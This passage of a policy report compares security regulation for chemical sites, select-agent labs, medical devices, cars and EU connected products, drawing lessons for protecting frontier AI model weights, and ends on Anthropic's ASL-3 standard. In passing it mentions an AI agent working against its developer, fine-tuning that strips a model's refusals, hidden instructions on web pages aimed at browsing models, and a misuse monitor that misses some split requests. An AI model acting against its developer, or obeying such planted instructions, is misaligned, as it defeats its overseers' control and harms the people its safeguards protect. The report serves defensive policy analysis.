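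Staff screening ended too. CFATS had required checks for terrorist ties on employees and unescorted visitors with access to restricted areas or critical assets, starting in December 2015 at the most dangerous sites and July 2019 at the rest. When the programme expired, the government was continuously checking about 500,000 people against its terrorist watchlist. Over the life of the programme, it found 13 who were on the list. That is a tiny share, and being on a watchlist doesn't prove that someone planned an attack. But the screening cost only about $500,000 a year, and the 13 don't include anyone who decided not to apply because they would be checked.

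Site owners can replace some of what they lost by hiring guards and checking criminal records, but they have no access to the watchlist. GAO therefore recommended that CISA find a way for owners to voluntarily have their staff screened against it. The department rejected the idea in a letter of 24 August 2026, citing legal, privacy and resource problems. It still described the CFATS authority as expired in that letter, so Congress had not restored it three years after the lapse.

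CISA has not assessed how the lapse affected security, and it no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form that GAO could analyse. It offers free advice and training through its voluntary ChemLock programme, but most on-site assessments have stopped. Active CISA staff working on the chemical sector fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later. Company representatives told GAO that they used to discuss weaknesses candidly with officials who knew their sites, but no longer knew whom to call.

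### The select agent rules

A select agent is a pathogen or toxin that the US government lists because it could severely threaten human, animal or plant health. Examples include the Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and botulinum toxin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture jointly oversee select agents.

Nobody may possess, use or transfer a select agent without a certificate of registration, unless an exemption applies. Under the rules in the eCFR, each certificate covers one location, named agents and particular activities, and lasts at most three years. A laboratory must get approval before it adds an agent, changes its activities or replaces the official responsible for compliance. Nuclear operators, by contrast, can make some changes before reporting them.

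A registered laboratory must write three plans. eCFR's *Security*, the Department of Agriculture's version of the rule, requires a security plan based on a risk assessment of the site, with stronger protection for more dangerous agents. eCFR's *Biosafety* requires a plan for preventing accidents that matches the risk of the agent and its intended use. eCFR's *Incident response* requires a plan, also based on a risk assessment of the site, that describes how staff will respond to theft, loss, a release or a discrepancy in the inventory. The laboratory must review all three plans every year, test them in drills at least once a year, and revise them where necessary after any drill or incident.

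The government has also maintained this advice better than its advice for chemical sites. The Federal Select Agent Program revised its *Security Plan* (2012), a guide to writing the first of these plans, in 2013, 2017 and 2020. Some revisions only corrected errors, but the 2017 edition added requirements for the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1.

Access depends on background checks by the Attorney General's staff on the laboratory, its responsible official, its private owners and each person who will handle the agents. The government may refuse, suspend or revoke a registration if federal agencies reasonably suspect that the laboratory, its responsible official or an owner has links to terrorism or works for a foreign power. Laboratories with Tier 1 agents must also assess whether employees are suitable, both before giving them access and afterwards.

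### What AI developers could borrow

Tiers would let a regulator concentrate on the few models that would be most dangerous if stolen, and Mitch and colleagues include tiers in their proposed AI regime. But a model's hazard is harder to measure than a chemical's. A chemical company can weigh a drum and look up the threshold, while a developer has to test a model to find out what it can do, and the results may change when somebody fine-tunes the model or connects it to new tools. Because so many chemical companies misreported a distance, a regulator should not rely on developers' own test results either.

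The select agent rules suggest two ways to handle this uncertainty. The government can exempt a weakened strain of a pathogen, but the full rules apply again if anyone restores its virulence. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests resembles a weakened strain, but a thief can undo that training, so the tier of protection against theft should depend on what the model can do without its safeguards. The rules also cover unexpected discoveries. A hospital laboratory that finds Ebola in a patient's sample must report it immediately, secure it, and normally destroy or transfer it within seven days. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability late in testing could face a similar deadline for moving the weights to stronger protection.

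Government vetting would cost little at the scale of a few AI companies, but it would need a legal basis that can't expire as easily as CFATS did. It should also look for agents of foreign powers, as the select agent rules do, because terrorist watchlists would miss most of the people a developer worries about. A check at hiring would not catch a researcher who takes a bribe three years later, so staff would also need continued assessment.

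Vetting also depends on controlling who enters. Port workers in the United States carry a credential that involves a federal security check, and CFATS sites could use it for their own staff. GAO found that, in inspections between fiscal years 2019 and 2024, the Coast Guard recorded 888 deficiencies, and 83 violations that were more serious, in how port facilities applied the scheme. Some of the violations involved unescorted people entering secure areas. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a contractor or an AI agent reaching the model weights through an unvetted account.

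Drills may work even better for AI than for pathogens, because a laboratory cannot release anthrax to test its response. An AI developer can create a worthless file as large as the real weights, ask a trusted employee to steal it, and time how long the security team takes to notice. The developer could keep the same records of each drill as a chemical site does, including who took part, what they tested and what they learned.

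An inventory can reveal the theft of uranium or a drum of chemicals, but not the theft of model weights by copying, because the original stays in place. Inventories are already less reliable for pathogens, since a thief can take a few cells from a vial and grow more elsewhere without changing the number of vials. A developer should keep a register of every authorised copy of the weights and the server that holds it, but even a perfect register cannot reveal an unauthorised copy elsewhere.

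## Medical devices: threat models submitted before sale

A medical device spends years on hospital networks, where its maker can't guard it, so US law requires a security check before the sale. Since 29 March 2023, a company seeking approval to sell a new internet-capable device has had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) security documents along with the usual evidence that the device is safe and works. The FDA can keep the device off the market if those documents are inadequate. Car makers face a comparable check, called type approval, in many countries.

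### What the law requires and what the FDA recommends

Congress created this duty in December 2022 by adding section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, applies to any "cyber device", meaning one that includes software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets the ability to connect broadly. Even a USB port that technicians use only for repairs is enough, because somebody could connect the device to the internet through it.

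The maker must submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale. It must also run processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure, issue patches, and provide a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components, including any purchased or open-source ones.

The FDA's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains how a maker can show that its device is secure, and it recommends a threat model. The law itself does not mention one. Because the guidance is not binding, a maker may use another method that satisfies the law.

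The current version of the FDA's premarket cybersecurity guidance dates from 3 February 2026. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as a "Level 2" update, a category for minor changes. The FDA mainly wanted to match the guidance to new manufacturing quality rules that had taken effect the day before.

| Document | What the maker puts in it | Basis |
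|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Possible attacks on the device and the systems around it, countermeasures, and assumptions about where hospitals will use it | Guidance |
| Security risk assessment | How easily an attacker could exploit each weakness, and what risk remains after the controls | Guidance |
| Architecture views | Diagrams and text showing every connection, attacks that could harm several patients, the route for updates, and functions where a breach could affect safety | Guidance |
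| Software bill of materials | The software components; the guidance adds each one's support status and end-of-support date | Law |
| Test results | Evidence that the controls work, including reports from testers who tried to break in | Guidance |
| Management plan | Who looks for new flaws, how often, how quickly patches will be ready and how the maker will tell customers | Law |

A riskier device needs more documentation. A simple thermometer with no connections needs little, but it would need much more if its readings automatically controlled a treatment. The maker's own risk assessment largely determines how much to submit, whereas under the chemical rules the government placed each site in a tier.

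The FDA also advises makers to assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness, rather than estimate the probability of an attack from past incidents. Engineers can use past failures to predict how often a motor will fail, but an attacker may try something new. If a hired tester exploits a weakness before the device is sold, the maker should expect real attackers to find it easier to exploit as the device ages.

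### One pump, from threat to patch

Suppose a company wants to sell an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. A hospital server sends the rate to the pump over the hospital's network. The FDA recommends assuming that an attacker controls this network and can alter, drop or replay messages. The company's threat model therefore includes an attacker who records a genuine command to give a patient an extra dose and sends it again an hour later. Encrypting the command would not prevent this, because the attacker can replay a message without decrypting it.

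As a control, the company designs the pump to accept only commands with cryptographic proof of the sender and a number that the server never uses twice. When the attacker replays the command, the pump rejects it because its number has already been used. The pump also rejects any rate outside a safe range. Each pump has its own secret key, so an attacker who takes one apart can't use its key to control the others on the ward. If the network fails, the pump continues at the last valid rate and sounds an alarm.

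The company then tests the controls. Its staff replay a thousand recorded commands to check that the pump rejects them all, and send malformed messages to see whether it crashes. Outside specialists spend two weeks trying to break in by any method they like. The company submits the specialists' original report, which states how independent they were, how long they worked, what they tried and what they found. If the company decides not to fix a problem they found, it must explain why.

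Two years after the pump goes on sale, a researcher discovers a flaw in an open-source library that the pump uses to check who sent a command. The company searches its software bills of materials and finds the library in two of its pump models. Because an attacker could use the flaw to change a dose, the company prepares an emergency patch. The pumps accept only updates digitally signed by the company, and they block returns to older versions so that an attacker can't reinstall the flawed one. Before releasing the patch, the company repeats the replay test.

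These steps only help a reviewer who can connect them. The FDA therefore recommends traceability, meaning that the maker links each threat to a risk, a control, a test and the relevant software components. A reviewer who reads about replayed commands in the threat model can follow a reference to the rule about single-use numbers, and from there to the test report. The reviewer can also easily see when a threat has no test. When the library fails, the maker can follow the links in the other direction to see which controls depended on it.

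Traceability can't reveal a threat the maker never thought of, because an unlisted threat leaves no gap in the links. Outside testers partly make up for this, since they choose their own attacks and may try one that isn't in the threat model.

### Keeping the file current

The law sets no deadline in days for patches. The maker must fix known unacceptable flaws on a "reasonably justified regular cycle", and must fix critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible, without waiting for the next cycle. The maker proposes and justifies the length of the cycle in its management plan. The FDA expects the maker to consider the harm an attacker could do, which would usually be greater with a surgical robot than with a thermometer, though an attacker could also use a thermometer to get into other hospital systems.

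The maker also needs a procedure for coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw and the company that can fix it agree on how and when to tell users. The FDA recommends updating the threat model and risk assessment whenever new threats or flaws appear, and repeating security tests regularly, such as every year.

Under the guidance, makers should track what percentage of flaws they fix, how long each fix takes after the flaw is found, and how long a released patch takes to be installed on devices in use. The last measure can matter most, because if a company writes a patch in 20 days but hospitals take another 200 to install it, some patients depend on a vulnerable pump for 220 days. During that time several versions of the software are in use, and the maker has to assess the risk of each.

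Some changes to a device need a new submission. The maker should provide the full set of security documents again for changes the FDA considers likely to affect security, such as a different encryption method, a new way to connect, or a new update mechanism. A new sterilisation method, or a changed algorithm that leaves the software's structure and connections alone, is unlikely to affect security. If such a change needs FDA review for other reasons, the maker can mostly refer to its earlier plan, but must still provide a software bill of materials and should say whether the device has any critical flaws. As at nuclear plants, the company makes the first judgement about whether a change needs permission.

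### Refusing a file, refusing a device

The FDA (2023) announced in the Federal Register that, before 1 October 2023, it generally would not refuse a file solely because it lacked the new security information. Since then, it has expected complete files. Makers that use the most common route to market, called a 510(k), must now submit through an electronic template. According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the agency puts a file on hold if the security section lacks accurate answers or relevant attachments.

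The FDA can refuse a device even when its file is complete. In a 510(k), the maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The FDA gives the example of a nursing station alarm that lacks the encryption to withstand a newly discovered threat. The agency would ask for more evidence and, if that were inadequate, would probably refuse clearance. Because the threat has changed, the FDA could refuse the new alarm even if it were no worse than the older one, which may still be in use.

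Refusal is a strong sanction because the FDA doesn't have to detect a violation or win a court case, and the maker earns nothing from the device until it fixes the problem. The maker also has to produce the evidence, so an unclear file delays the sale.

The FDA also has powers after a device is sold. The law prohibits makers of cyber devices from neglecting their security processes or failing to issue required patches. A flaw can also lead to a recall. *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, 2026) describes one such recall, of medical imaging software in November 2026.

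### The Illumina settlement

A device maker that sells to the government can also face a fraud claim under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that seek government money on false grounds. In July 2025 Illumina, a Californian maker of gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations about the security of its software. The Department of Justice's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* covers sales to federal agencies between February 2016 and September 2023.

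The government alleged that Illumina knowingly left security out of the design and monitoring of its software, gave its security staff too few resources and did not adequately correct features that created weaknesses. It also alleged the company falsely said its software met international and US security standards. According to the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the government considered the claims false "regardless of whether any actual cybersecurity breaches occurred". Illumina denied the allegations, and the case ended without a finding of liability. Restitution made up $4.3 million of the $9.8 million settlement.

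Erica Lenore, a former director at Illumina, started the case in 2023 by suing on the government's behalf, and she received $1.9 million of the settlement. According to the law firm Skadden's *DOJ Settlement With Medical Technology Company Signals Expanding Cybersecurity FCA Risk* (2025), her complaint alleged that Illumina gave ordinary users enough access to manipulate confidential patient data, wrote login details directly into its software and did too little to protect its machines against insiders.

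Orrick's *Medical Devices, Cybersecurity & The False Claims Act* (2025) points out that the FDA's quality rules at the time contained no specific security requirements. Lenore's complaint therefore relied on FDA guidance, which was not binding. The settlement doesn't turn that guidance into law, since no court ruled on the argument and the agreement does not cite the guidance. But the settlement gives companies a reason to check what they tell federal customers about security. Similar claims could arise only where government money is at stake. An AI developer that sold a model to a federal agency and misrepresented how well it protected the weights could face one, even if nobody had stolen the weights.

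### Older devices and missing evidence

Section 524B does not apply to submissions that the FDA received before 29 March 2023. A hospital may therefore be using two similar pumps, only one of which went through the new review. The law applies to the older pump only if its maker changes it in a way that requires a new submission for FDA review. Makers that improve their old devices may therefore face more scrutiny than those that leave them unchanged.

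Congress preserved the FDA's existing authority over the safety of older devices, including their security. But the agency has to apply it to devices that hospitals have already bought and whose makers may never have written a threat model. Some old hardware may lack the memory or processing power for new protections. The FDA now advises makers to leave spare capacity for future patches.

There is little public evidence of how much the law has improved security or what compliance costs. The FDA cites the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted hospitals and medical devices around the world, and a 2020 attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients. These incidents show why hospitals need secure devices, but they happened before the law and can't show whether it works. The patching figures that the FDA requests could help show this if the agency published industry totals and had figures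 for older devices to compare them with.

### When the product keeps changing

The FDA is considering how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, which the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page describes as neither guidance nor a policy proposal. According to MedTech Dive, no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way at the time. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that the agency had received hundreds of comments by November.

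Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes three difficulties with generative AI devices: users can ask them almost anything, they may answer similar questions differently, and their behaviour may change when someone, often another company, updates the underlying model. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the device maker would have to evaluate the finished device, and that the FDA wants to know how makers could detect and respond to their model supplier's updates. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for thorough monitoring afterwards.

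One idea in the FDA's discussion paper is to use the tests done before sale as a baseline. The maker would repeat them after a modification and compare the results, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, a review by the consultancy Innolitics. The maker could also agree a change control plan with the FDA in advance, setting out which modifications it may make and how it will test them. Under another proposal, the developer of a general-purpose model could file information about it directly with the agency, but this would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

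These ideas concern medical performance, but a frontier AI developer could use the same structure to address misuse. US law doesn't require developers to submit a file before releasing a model, though some federal proposals would introduce a review. Suppose a developer's threat model includes a customer who splits a request for help with a cyberattack into harmless-looking parts. The control is a monitor that examines everything the customer has asked. To test it, specialists make 500 such attempts, and the monitor catches 480. When customers find a new way to split requests, the developer improves the monitor and repeats the test.

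The monitor's result is harder to judge than the pump's, because the pump either rejects a replayed command or it doesn't, while the monitor misses 4 per cent of attempts. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success and the developer never closes the account, a customer who tries 50 times has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A regulator would have to decide what failure rate to accept, and would need to know how quickly the developer bans people who keep trying.

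The FDA treats a changed algorithm in a medical device as a minor security change if the structure and connections stay the same. Retraining an AI model would need a stricter rule, because fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals without changing its structure or connections. The developer should therefore repeat the safeguard tests after any retraining.

Repeating tests is not enough when a model gains new tools. A model given a web browser may encounter pages with hidden instructions from an attacker, which the original threat model may not cover. The FDA would expect a full set of security documents for a similar change to a medical device, such as adding a wireless connection to a pump. Developers could handle small, frequent updates under a change control plan and submit a new file only for changes outside it.

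A software bill of materials could help a developer find every server that runs a flawed library. It would help much less when a model starts giving dangerous answers, because developers usually can't trace a behaviour to one component or one item of training data. However, patching a model is easier than patching pumps, since a developer can change the model on its own servers for all its customers at once.

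A review before release would also come too late to prevent some thefts. A thief can copy an AI model's weights as soon as training produces them, perhaps months before release, whereas a pump can't hurt a patient until a hospital starts using it. To prevent these thefts, a regulator would need to review the developer's security plan before training began.

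## Cars and connected products: risk files kept current for years

In countries that apply UN Regulation No. 155, a national authority first certifies that a car maker can manage cyber security properly, then approves the security of each type of vehicle the company wants to sell. The company must keep its risk assessment current for as long as cars of that type are in use. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act extends the duty to maintain a risk file to most other connected products, but usually doesn't require approval before sale.

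### Certifying the company, then the car

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the regulation on 24 June 2020, and it took effect on 22 January 2021, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the car security company VicOne. The regulation covers cars, lorries, buses and trailers that have at least one electronic control unit, a small computer that runs a function such as braking. The EU set a deadline of July 2024 for new cars. Auto Express reported that buyers would not be able to register a model that failed to meet the rules after that date.

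The current text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), also covers motorcycles, with easier terms for types approved before 1 July 2029. To get its company certificate, a maker must show how its staff identify and treat risks, test vehicles, watch for attacks and manage suppliers. These processes must run from development through production and until the last vehicle of the type is off the road. The certificate lasts at most three years. The authority can check the company at any time and must withdraw the certificate if the company no longer meets the requirements.

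For each vehicle type, the maker then submits a risk assessment, a description of its protections and its test results. The authority, or a technical service working for it, checks the documents and tests a vehicle, focusing on the risks the maker rated high. It may run these tests with the maker. A medical device maker, by contrast, sends the FDA the results of its own tests.

The authority must refuse approval if the maker skipped part of the risk assessment, left an identified risk without proportionate protection, tested too little or supplied too little information.

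One country's approval is valid in the others that apply the regulation, so a maker might apply wherever the authority is most lenient. To discourage this, each authority must share its methods with the others before it grants its first approval, and they have 14 days to comment. The Italian Ministry of Sustainable Infrastructure and Mobility's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022) is one such description of methods, with separate procedures for the company and the vehicle.

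### The list of threats

An annex to the regulation lists nearly 70 examples of threats and weaknesses in seven groups, along with protections for most of them. The maker must consider every threat on the list and any other relevant risk.

| Group | Example from the annex | Matching protection |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's servers | Staff abuse their access | Controls against insiders |
| Communication channels | An attacker sends the car false messages | The car checks who sent each message and whether anyone altered it |
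| Software updates | An attacker obtains the keys that prove an update is genuine | Secure storage for the keys |
| Human error | Someone tricks the owner into loading malicious software | Each user gets only the access they need |
| External connections | An attacker plugs a device into the diagnostic port | Controls on the port |
| Data and code | Someone copies the maker's software from the car | Access controls |
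| Weak design | Engineers leave a testing port open | Good development practice and security testing |

In this regime, the government and the company each write part of the threat model. The authority can easily spot a listed threat that a maker has ignored, whereas an FDA reviewer has no binding list to compare a threat model with. But the annex describes only routes of attack and doesn't specify the attacker's size or budget. A maker could consider bribery of its staff but plan only for bribes an amateur could afford. The nuclear regulator's design basis threat prevents this by describing the attacker.

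Several entries on the list of threats to cars would fit an AI developer almost unchanged. An employee could abuse server access to steal model weights, which, like a car's software, are valuable and can be copied. A list for AI would also need to include threats such as distillation through a customer account and an AI agent that works against its developer.

### One threat, scored

The regulation doesn't prescribe a method for assessing risks, but its requirements map closely to the industry standard ISO/SAE 21434, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority. The standard, published in August 2021, describes a procedure called threat analysis and risk assessment.

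Suppose a carmaker sends software updates to its cars over the internet. It signs each update with a secret key, and the car installs only updates with a valid signature. An analyst could assess the theft of that key as follows. The ratings and points are illustrative.

1. **Asset.** The software that controls the brakes. The property to protect is its integrity, meaning that nobody alters it without permission.
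2. **Damage scenario.** The brakes fail while the car is moving because somebody has changed the software.
3. **Attack path.** The attacker tricks an engineer into revealing a password, enters the update server, copies the signing key, signs an altered brake program and sends it out. The cars accept it as genuine.
4. **Impact rating.** Severe, because people could die.
5. **Feasibility rating.** Medium, based on the points in the table below.
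6. **Risk value.** 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.
7. **Treatment.** Reduce the risk by moving the key into a tamper-resistant device that signs updates but never reveals the key, and by requiring two people to approve each signature.

For the fourth step, *Damage Scenario*, a glossary entry from the software company itemis, lists four categories of impact: safety, financial, operational and privacy. The analyst rates each from negligible to severe. Here the safety rating decides the result, although the maker would also face a costly recall.

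In the fifth step, the analyst adds up points for how difficult the attack is. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. If the impact is severe, these four ratings give risk values of 5, 4, 3 and 2.

| Difficulty for the attacker | Original design | With the protected key | After a flaw becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a week: 1 |
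| Expertise | One expert: 6 | Several experts: 8 | A competent technician: 3 |
| Knowledge of the system | Confidential: 7 | Confidential: 7 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Easy: 1 | Difficult: 10 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Ordinary: 0 | Ordinary: 0 | Ordinary: 0 |
| **Total** | **18** | **42** | **14** |
| **Feasibility** | **Medium** | **Very low** | **Medium** |
| **Risk value** | **4** | **2** | **4** |

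The protected key reduces the risk value to 2. The maker may then accept the remaining risk, recording its reasons. It could also have avoided the risk by dropping internet updates, or shared some of the cost through insurance.

The last column shows why the file needs upkeep. Two years later, a researcher finds a flaw in the tamper-resistant device and someone publishes a tool that exploits it. The risk value returns to 4, even though the maker hasn't changed anything in its cars. AI tools could similarly raise the risk values of many entries at once.

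The scores are less precise than they look. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) notes that the standard sets out high-level steps without specifying use cases, and compares two of the more detailed methods engineers have developed. Two careful analysts could therefore score the same attack differently. The impact scale also stops at "severe", which could apply to an attack on one car or on 100,000. An AI developer would need higher grades, since the worst outcomes in its threat model could kill far more people than a car crash.

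### Years of upkeep

At least once a year, the maker must report to the authority on what its monitoring has found, including new attacks, and confirm that its protections still work. The authority must check the report and can require the maker to fix whatever no longer works. If the report or the maker's response is inadequate, the authority may withdraw the company's certificate. It must then reconsider the approvals of all vehicle types that relied on the certificate, and may withdraw those too.

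The maker must also notify the authority of any change to a vehicle type that affects its security or the required documents. The maker judges whether a change affects security, as nuclear operators and medical device makers do. But once it reports a change, the authority decides whether the existing approval still covers the vehicle or more tests are needed.

For at least ten years after production ends, the authority keeps the approval file and the maker keeps any supporting material it opened for inspection. If a company makes a car from 2026 to 2033, the original risk assessment must be kept until at least 2043. Investigators could use it to find out whether the maker had foreseen an attack.

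Enforcement may get harder once production stops. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists a request for guidance on the legal basis for duties that continue after that point, and on which authority they concern. Withdrawing approval from a car no longer in production would do the maker little harm. The company certificate gives the authority more leverage, because a maker that neglects its old cars could lose the right to sell new ones.

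### Models withdrawn in 2024

The regulation's clearest effect so far has been to end EU sales of some older cars. Porsche stopped selling its petrol-engined Macan there in spring 2024. The company told the magazine Autocar that the platform "will not be converted" to the EU's safety rules (*Porsche Macan to stay in UK as EU sales end*). The Macan went on sale in 2014, and Porsche had developed it before regulators settled the details of the security rules.

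Porsche also withdrew most versions of its 718 Boxster and Cayman sports cars. The company said compliance would mean redeveloping the cars' electrical architecture, which would be too costly and take too long (BusinessLive, 2024).

S&P Global Mobility, a market research firm, confirmed that the regulation had affected five of the nine models widely cited in press reports: the three Porsches and Audi's R8 and TT. It estimated that updating an existing model would cost more than $1 million, even for a very small car with few features, and thought withdrawal made sense for cars with low sales or near the end of their production. A €20 million redesign would add €100 to the cost of each car if the maker expected to sell another 200,000, but €10,000 if it expected to sell 2,000.

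The regulation made allowances for older designs. A maker that could show it had been unable to develop a vehicle type under a certified management system only had to demonstrate that it had considered security adequately during development. It could also substitute another protection when a listed one was technically impossible. Porsche still decided against updating the cars. A regulator can therefore remove a product from the market without formally refusing it.

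These withdrawals don't show that the cars were easy to hack, or that the regulation has prevented attacks. The Macan stayed on sale in the UK, and Macans already on EU roads remained in use. The effect on competition is also uncertain. Hogg (2024) suggested in *Fortune* that the rules could help Chinese brands, but a company with newer designs would have less old technology to replace wherever it was based.

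An old AI model could be withdrawn in the same way if its developer found that new safeguards cost more than the model earned. That would reduce the number of poorly protected models in service. But the developer would also have to delete or protect the stored weights, because a thief could still use them.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software sold or supplied commercially in the EU that can connect to a device or network, such as routers, smart door locks, baby monitors and phone apps. The Act excludes medical devices and vehicles under the EU's type approval rules because both have their own security rules.

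Before selling a product, the maker must assess its security risks and put the assessment in a technical file. The assessment covers the product's intended and reasonably foreseeable uses, its conditions of use and the assets to protect. The maker must also state which of the Act's main security requirements apply and how the product meets them. If a requirement doesn't apply, the file must explain why.

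The maker must update the assessment as appropriate and fix vulnerabilities throughout the product's support period, which lasts at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. The maker keeps the file for ten years after the sale or for the whole support period, whichever is longer.

For most products, the maker checks its own compliance and then attaches the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. Firewalls and some other sensitive products need an outside assessment. Nobody has to approve an ordinary product's file before sale, though national authorities can demand it later. This makes the Act easier to apply to thousands of companies, but a poor risk assessment is more likely to go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

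One set of duties already applies to makers. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report severe security incidents and any flaw they know an attacker has exploited. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, gives the deadlines.

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the maker becomes aware |
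| Fuller notification with an initial assessment | 72 hours after the maker becomes aware |
| Final report on an exploited flaw | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the 72-hour notification |

The maker files each report once, through a platform that was live by mid-September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). The platform sends the report to ENISA and to the national response team that handles the maker's reports. That team shares it with teams in other countries where the product is on sale. In exceptional circumstances, the team may delay sharing a report, because a collection of unpatched flaws would be useful to attackers.

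The reporting duty covers products already on the market. The rules on how governments designate outside assessors have applied since 11 June 2026. Makers' other duties apply from 11 December 2027, and products sold before then are exempt unless somebody substantially modifies them afterwards. A security patch that only reduces risk doesn't usually count as one of these modifications. A new feature can count if it changes what the product does or gives attackers another way in. The maker must then check compliance again, with an outside assessor if the product needed one the first time.

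*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* (European Commission, July 2026) introduces non-binding guidance on this question and others, with 67 practical examples.

A company that breaks the main security or reporting duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover passes €600 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion can be fined up to €250 million. A company that misleads an authority asking for information can be fined up to €5 million or 1 per cent of turnover. Authorities can also have an unsafe product withdrawn or recalled.

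### AI models offered only online

The Act defines a covered product as hardware or software together with its "remote data processing solutions". These are online services that the product needs to perform one of its functions and that the maker designed, or had designed under its responsibility. The Act therefore covers a remote service only as part of a product.

A developer that offers a model only through a website or a programming interface is therefore mostly outside the Act. The Commission's guidance supports this reading because, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), it distinguishes software products from services provided only remotely. The Act's preamble also excludes websites that don't support a product's functions.

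If the developer also sells a phone app that sends questions to the model, the app is a product and the service that answers the questions is part of it, so the developer would have to include that service in its risk assessment. But the Act doesn't require the developer to manage the security risks of its whole network. The servers where it trains its next model, and perhaps those holding the master copy of the weights, would probably fall outside the assessment.

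If another company builds an app on the developer's model, the model isn't part of that company's product either, because it is a service designed outside that company's responsibility. A downloadable model is harder to classify because the Act defines software as computer code, which describes the program that runs a model better than it describes a file of weights.

Medium-sized and larger cloud providers fall under a separate EU security law, the NIS 2 Directive. Some AI systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk are also products under the Cyber Resilience Act, and their makers must consider attacks such as planting harmful material in the training data. But the Cyber Resilience Act mainly protects products from attackers and was not written to stop a paying customer from using a model to plan a crime.

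### Two layers for AI developers

Approving the company and the product separately would suit AI developers because much of their security work is common to all their models. The same staff, servers and alarms protect the weights of each new release. A regulator could examine these once for a company certificate, then review only what differs between models, such as dangerous abilities and customer-facing safeguards. The company certificate would cover most of the protection against theft, leaving most of the protection against misuse to the model approval.

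Suppose a developer releases six models a year, and a regulator needs 60 working days to review the developer and 10 to review each model. Over three years, repeating both reviews for every release would take 1,260 working days, while reviewing the developer once and each of the 18 models would take 240. The regulator could also certify the developer before it trained a model, instead of waiting for a release.

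Regulators would have to decide when two releases count as the same model. Under the car regulation, vehicles belong to different types if the maker gives them different designations or if their electronic architecture or external connections differ in essential ways that matter for security. Like the FDA's approach to changed algorithms, that rule would miss a model that retraining had made more dangerous. The definition would have to include test results, so that a large enough rise in a dangerous ability required a new approval.

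Three years would also be too long for an AI developer's certificate to remain valid. A regulator could limit it to one year, or require a fresh review when the developer's models crossed a set level of danger. Even a recent certificate would prove only that the company had good procedures when the assessors visited. Staff might stop following them afterwards, so unannounced tests would have to continue between reviews.

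Withdrawing a developer's certificate could affect all its models, including those that hospitals and other businesses depend on, so a regulator might hesitate to do it even when the developer deserved it. Under the car regulation, when a company loses its certificate, the authority reconsiders each of its vehicle approvals but does not automatically cancel them. An AI regulator could similarly bar a developer from training or releasing new models until it had fixed its security, while letting existing services continue.

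## Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard and other voluntary plans

No US regulator has to approve a frontier AI developer's security plan. The largest developers write their own frameworks, decide which models need protection and judge whether they have provided it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published enough about its plan to allow a comparison with the older industries.

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It designed them for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could give such help, but the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some related tests. The company could no longer rule out the possibility, so it applied the protections as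 a precaution. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes two standards, one against theft of the model's weights and one against misuse.

### Attackers inside and outside the standard

The security standard is meant to protect the weights against "most attackers", and Anthropic lists which ones.

| Attackers | Covered | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Non-state groups | Activist hackers, criminals, terrorists and corporate spies | About ten groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from unknown software flaws |
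| States | Broad campaigns that use known techniques | Programmes that target Anthropic specifically |
| Employees | Staff with no access to systems that process the weights | Staff who have such access or can request it, and staff working for a state |

Anthropic excludes the strongest groups because it expects tests to confirm that the model would not add much to the harm they can already do. This reasoning makes sense for weapons, but a foreign intelligence service might want the model's weights for another reason, such as helping its country's AI companies catch up.

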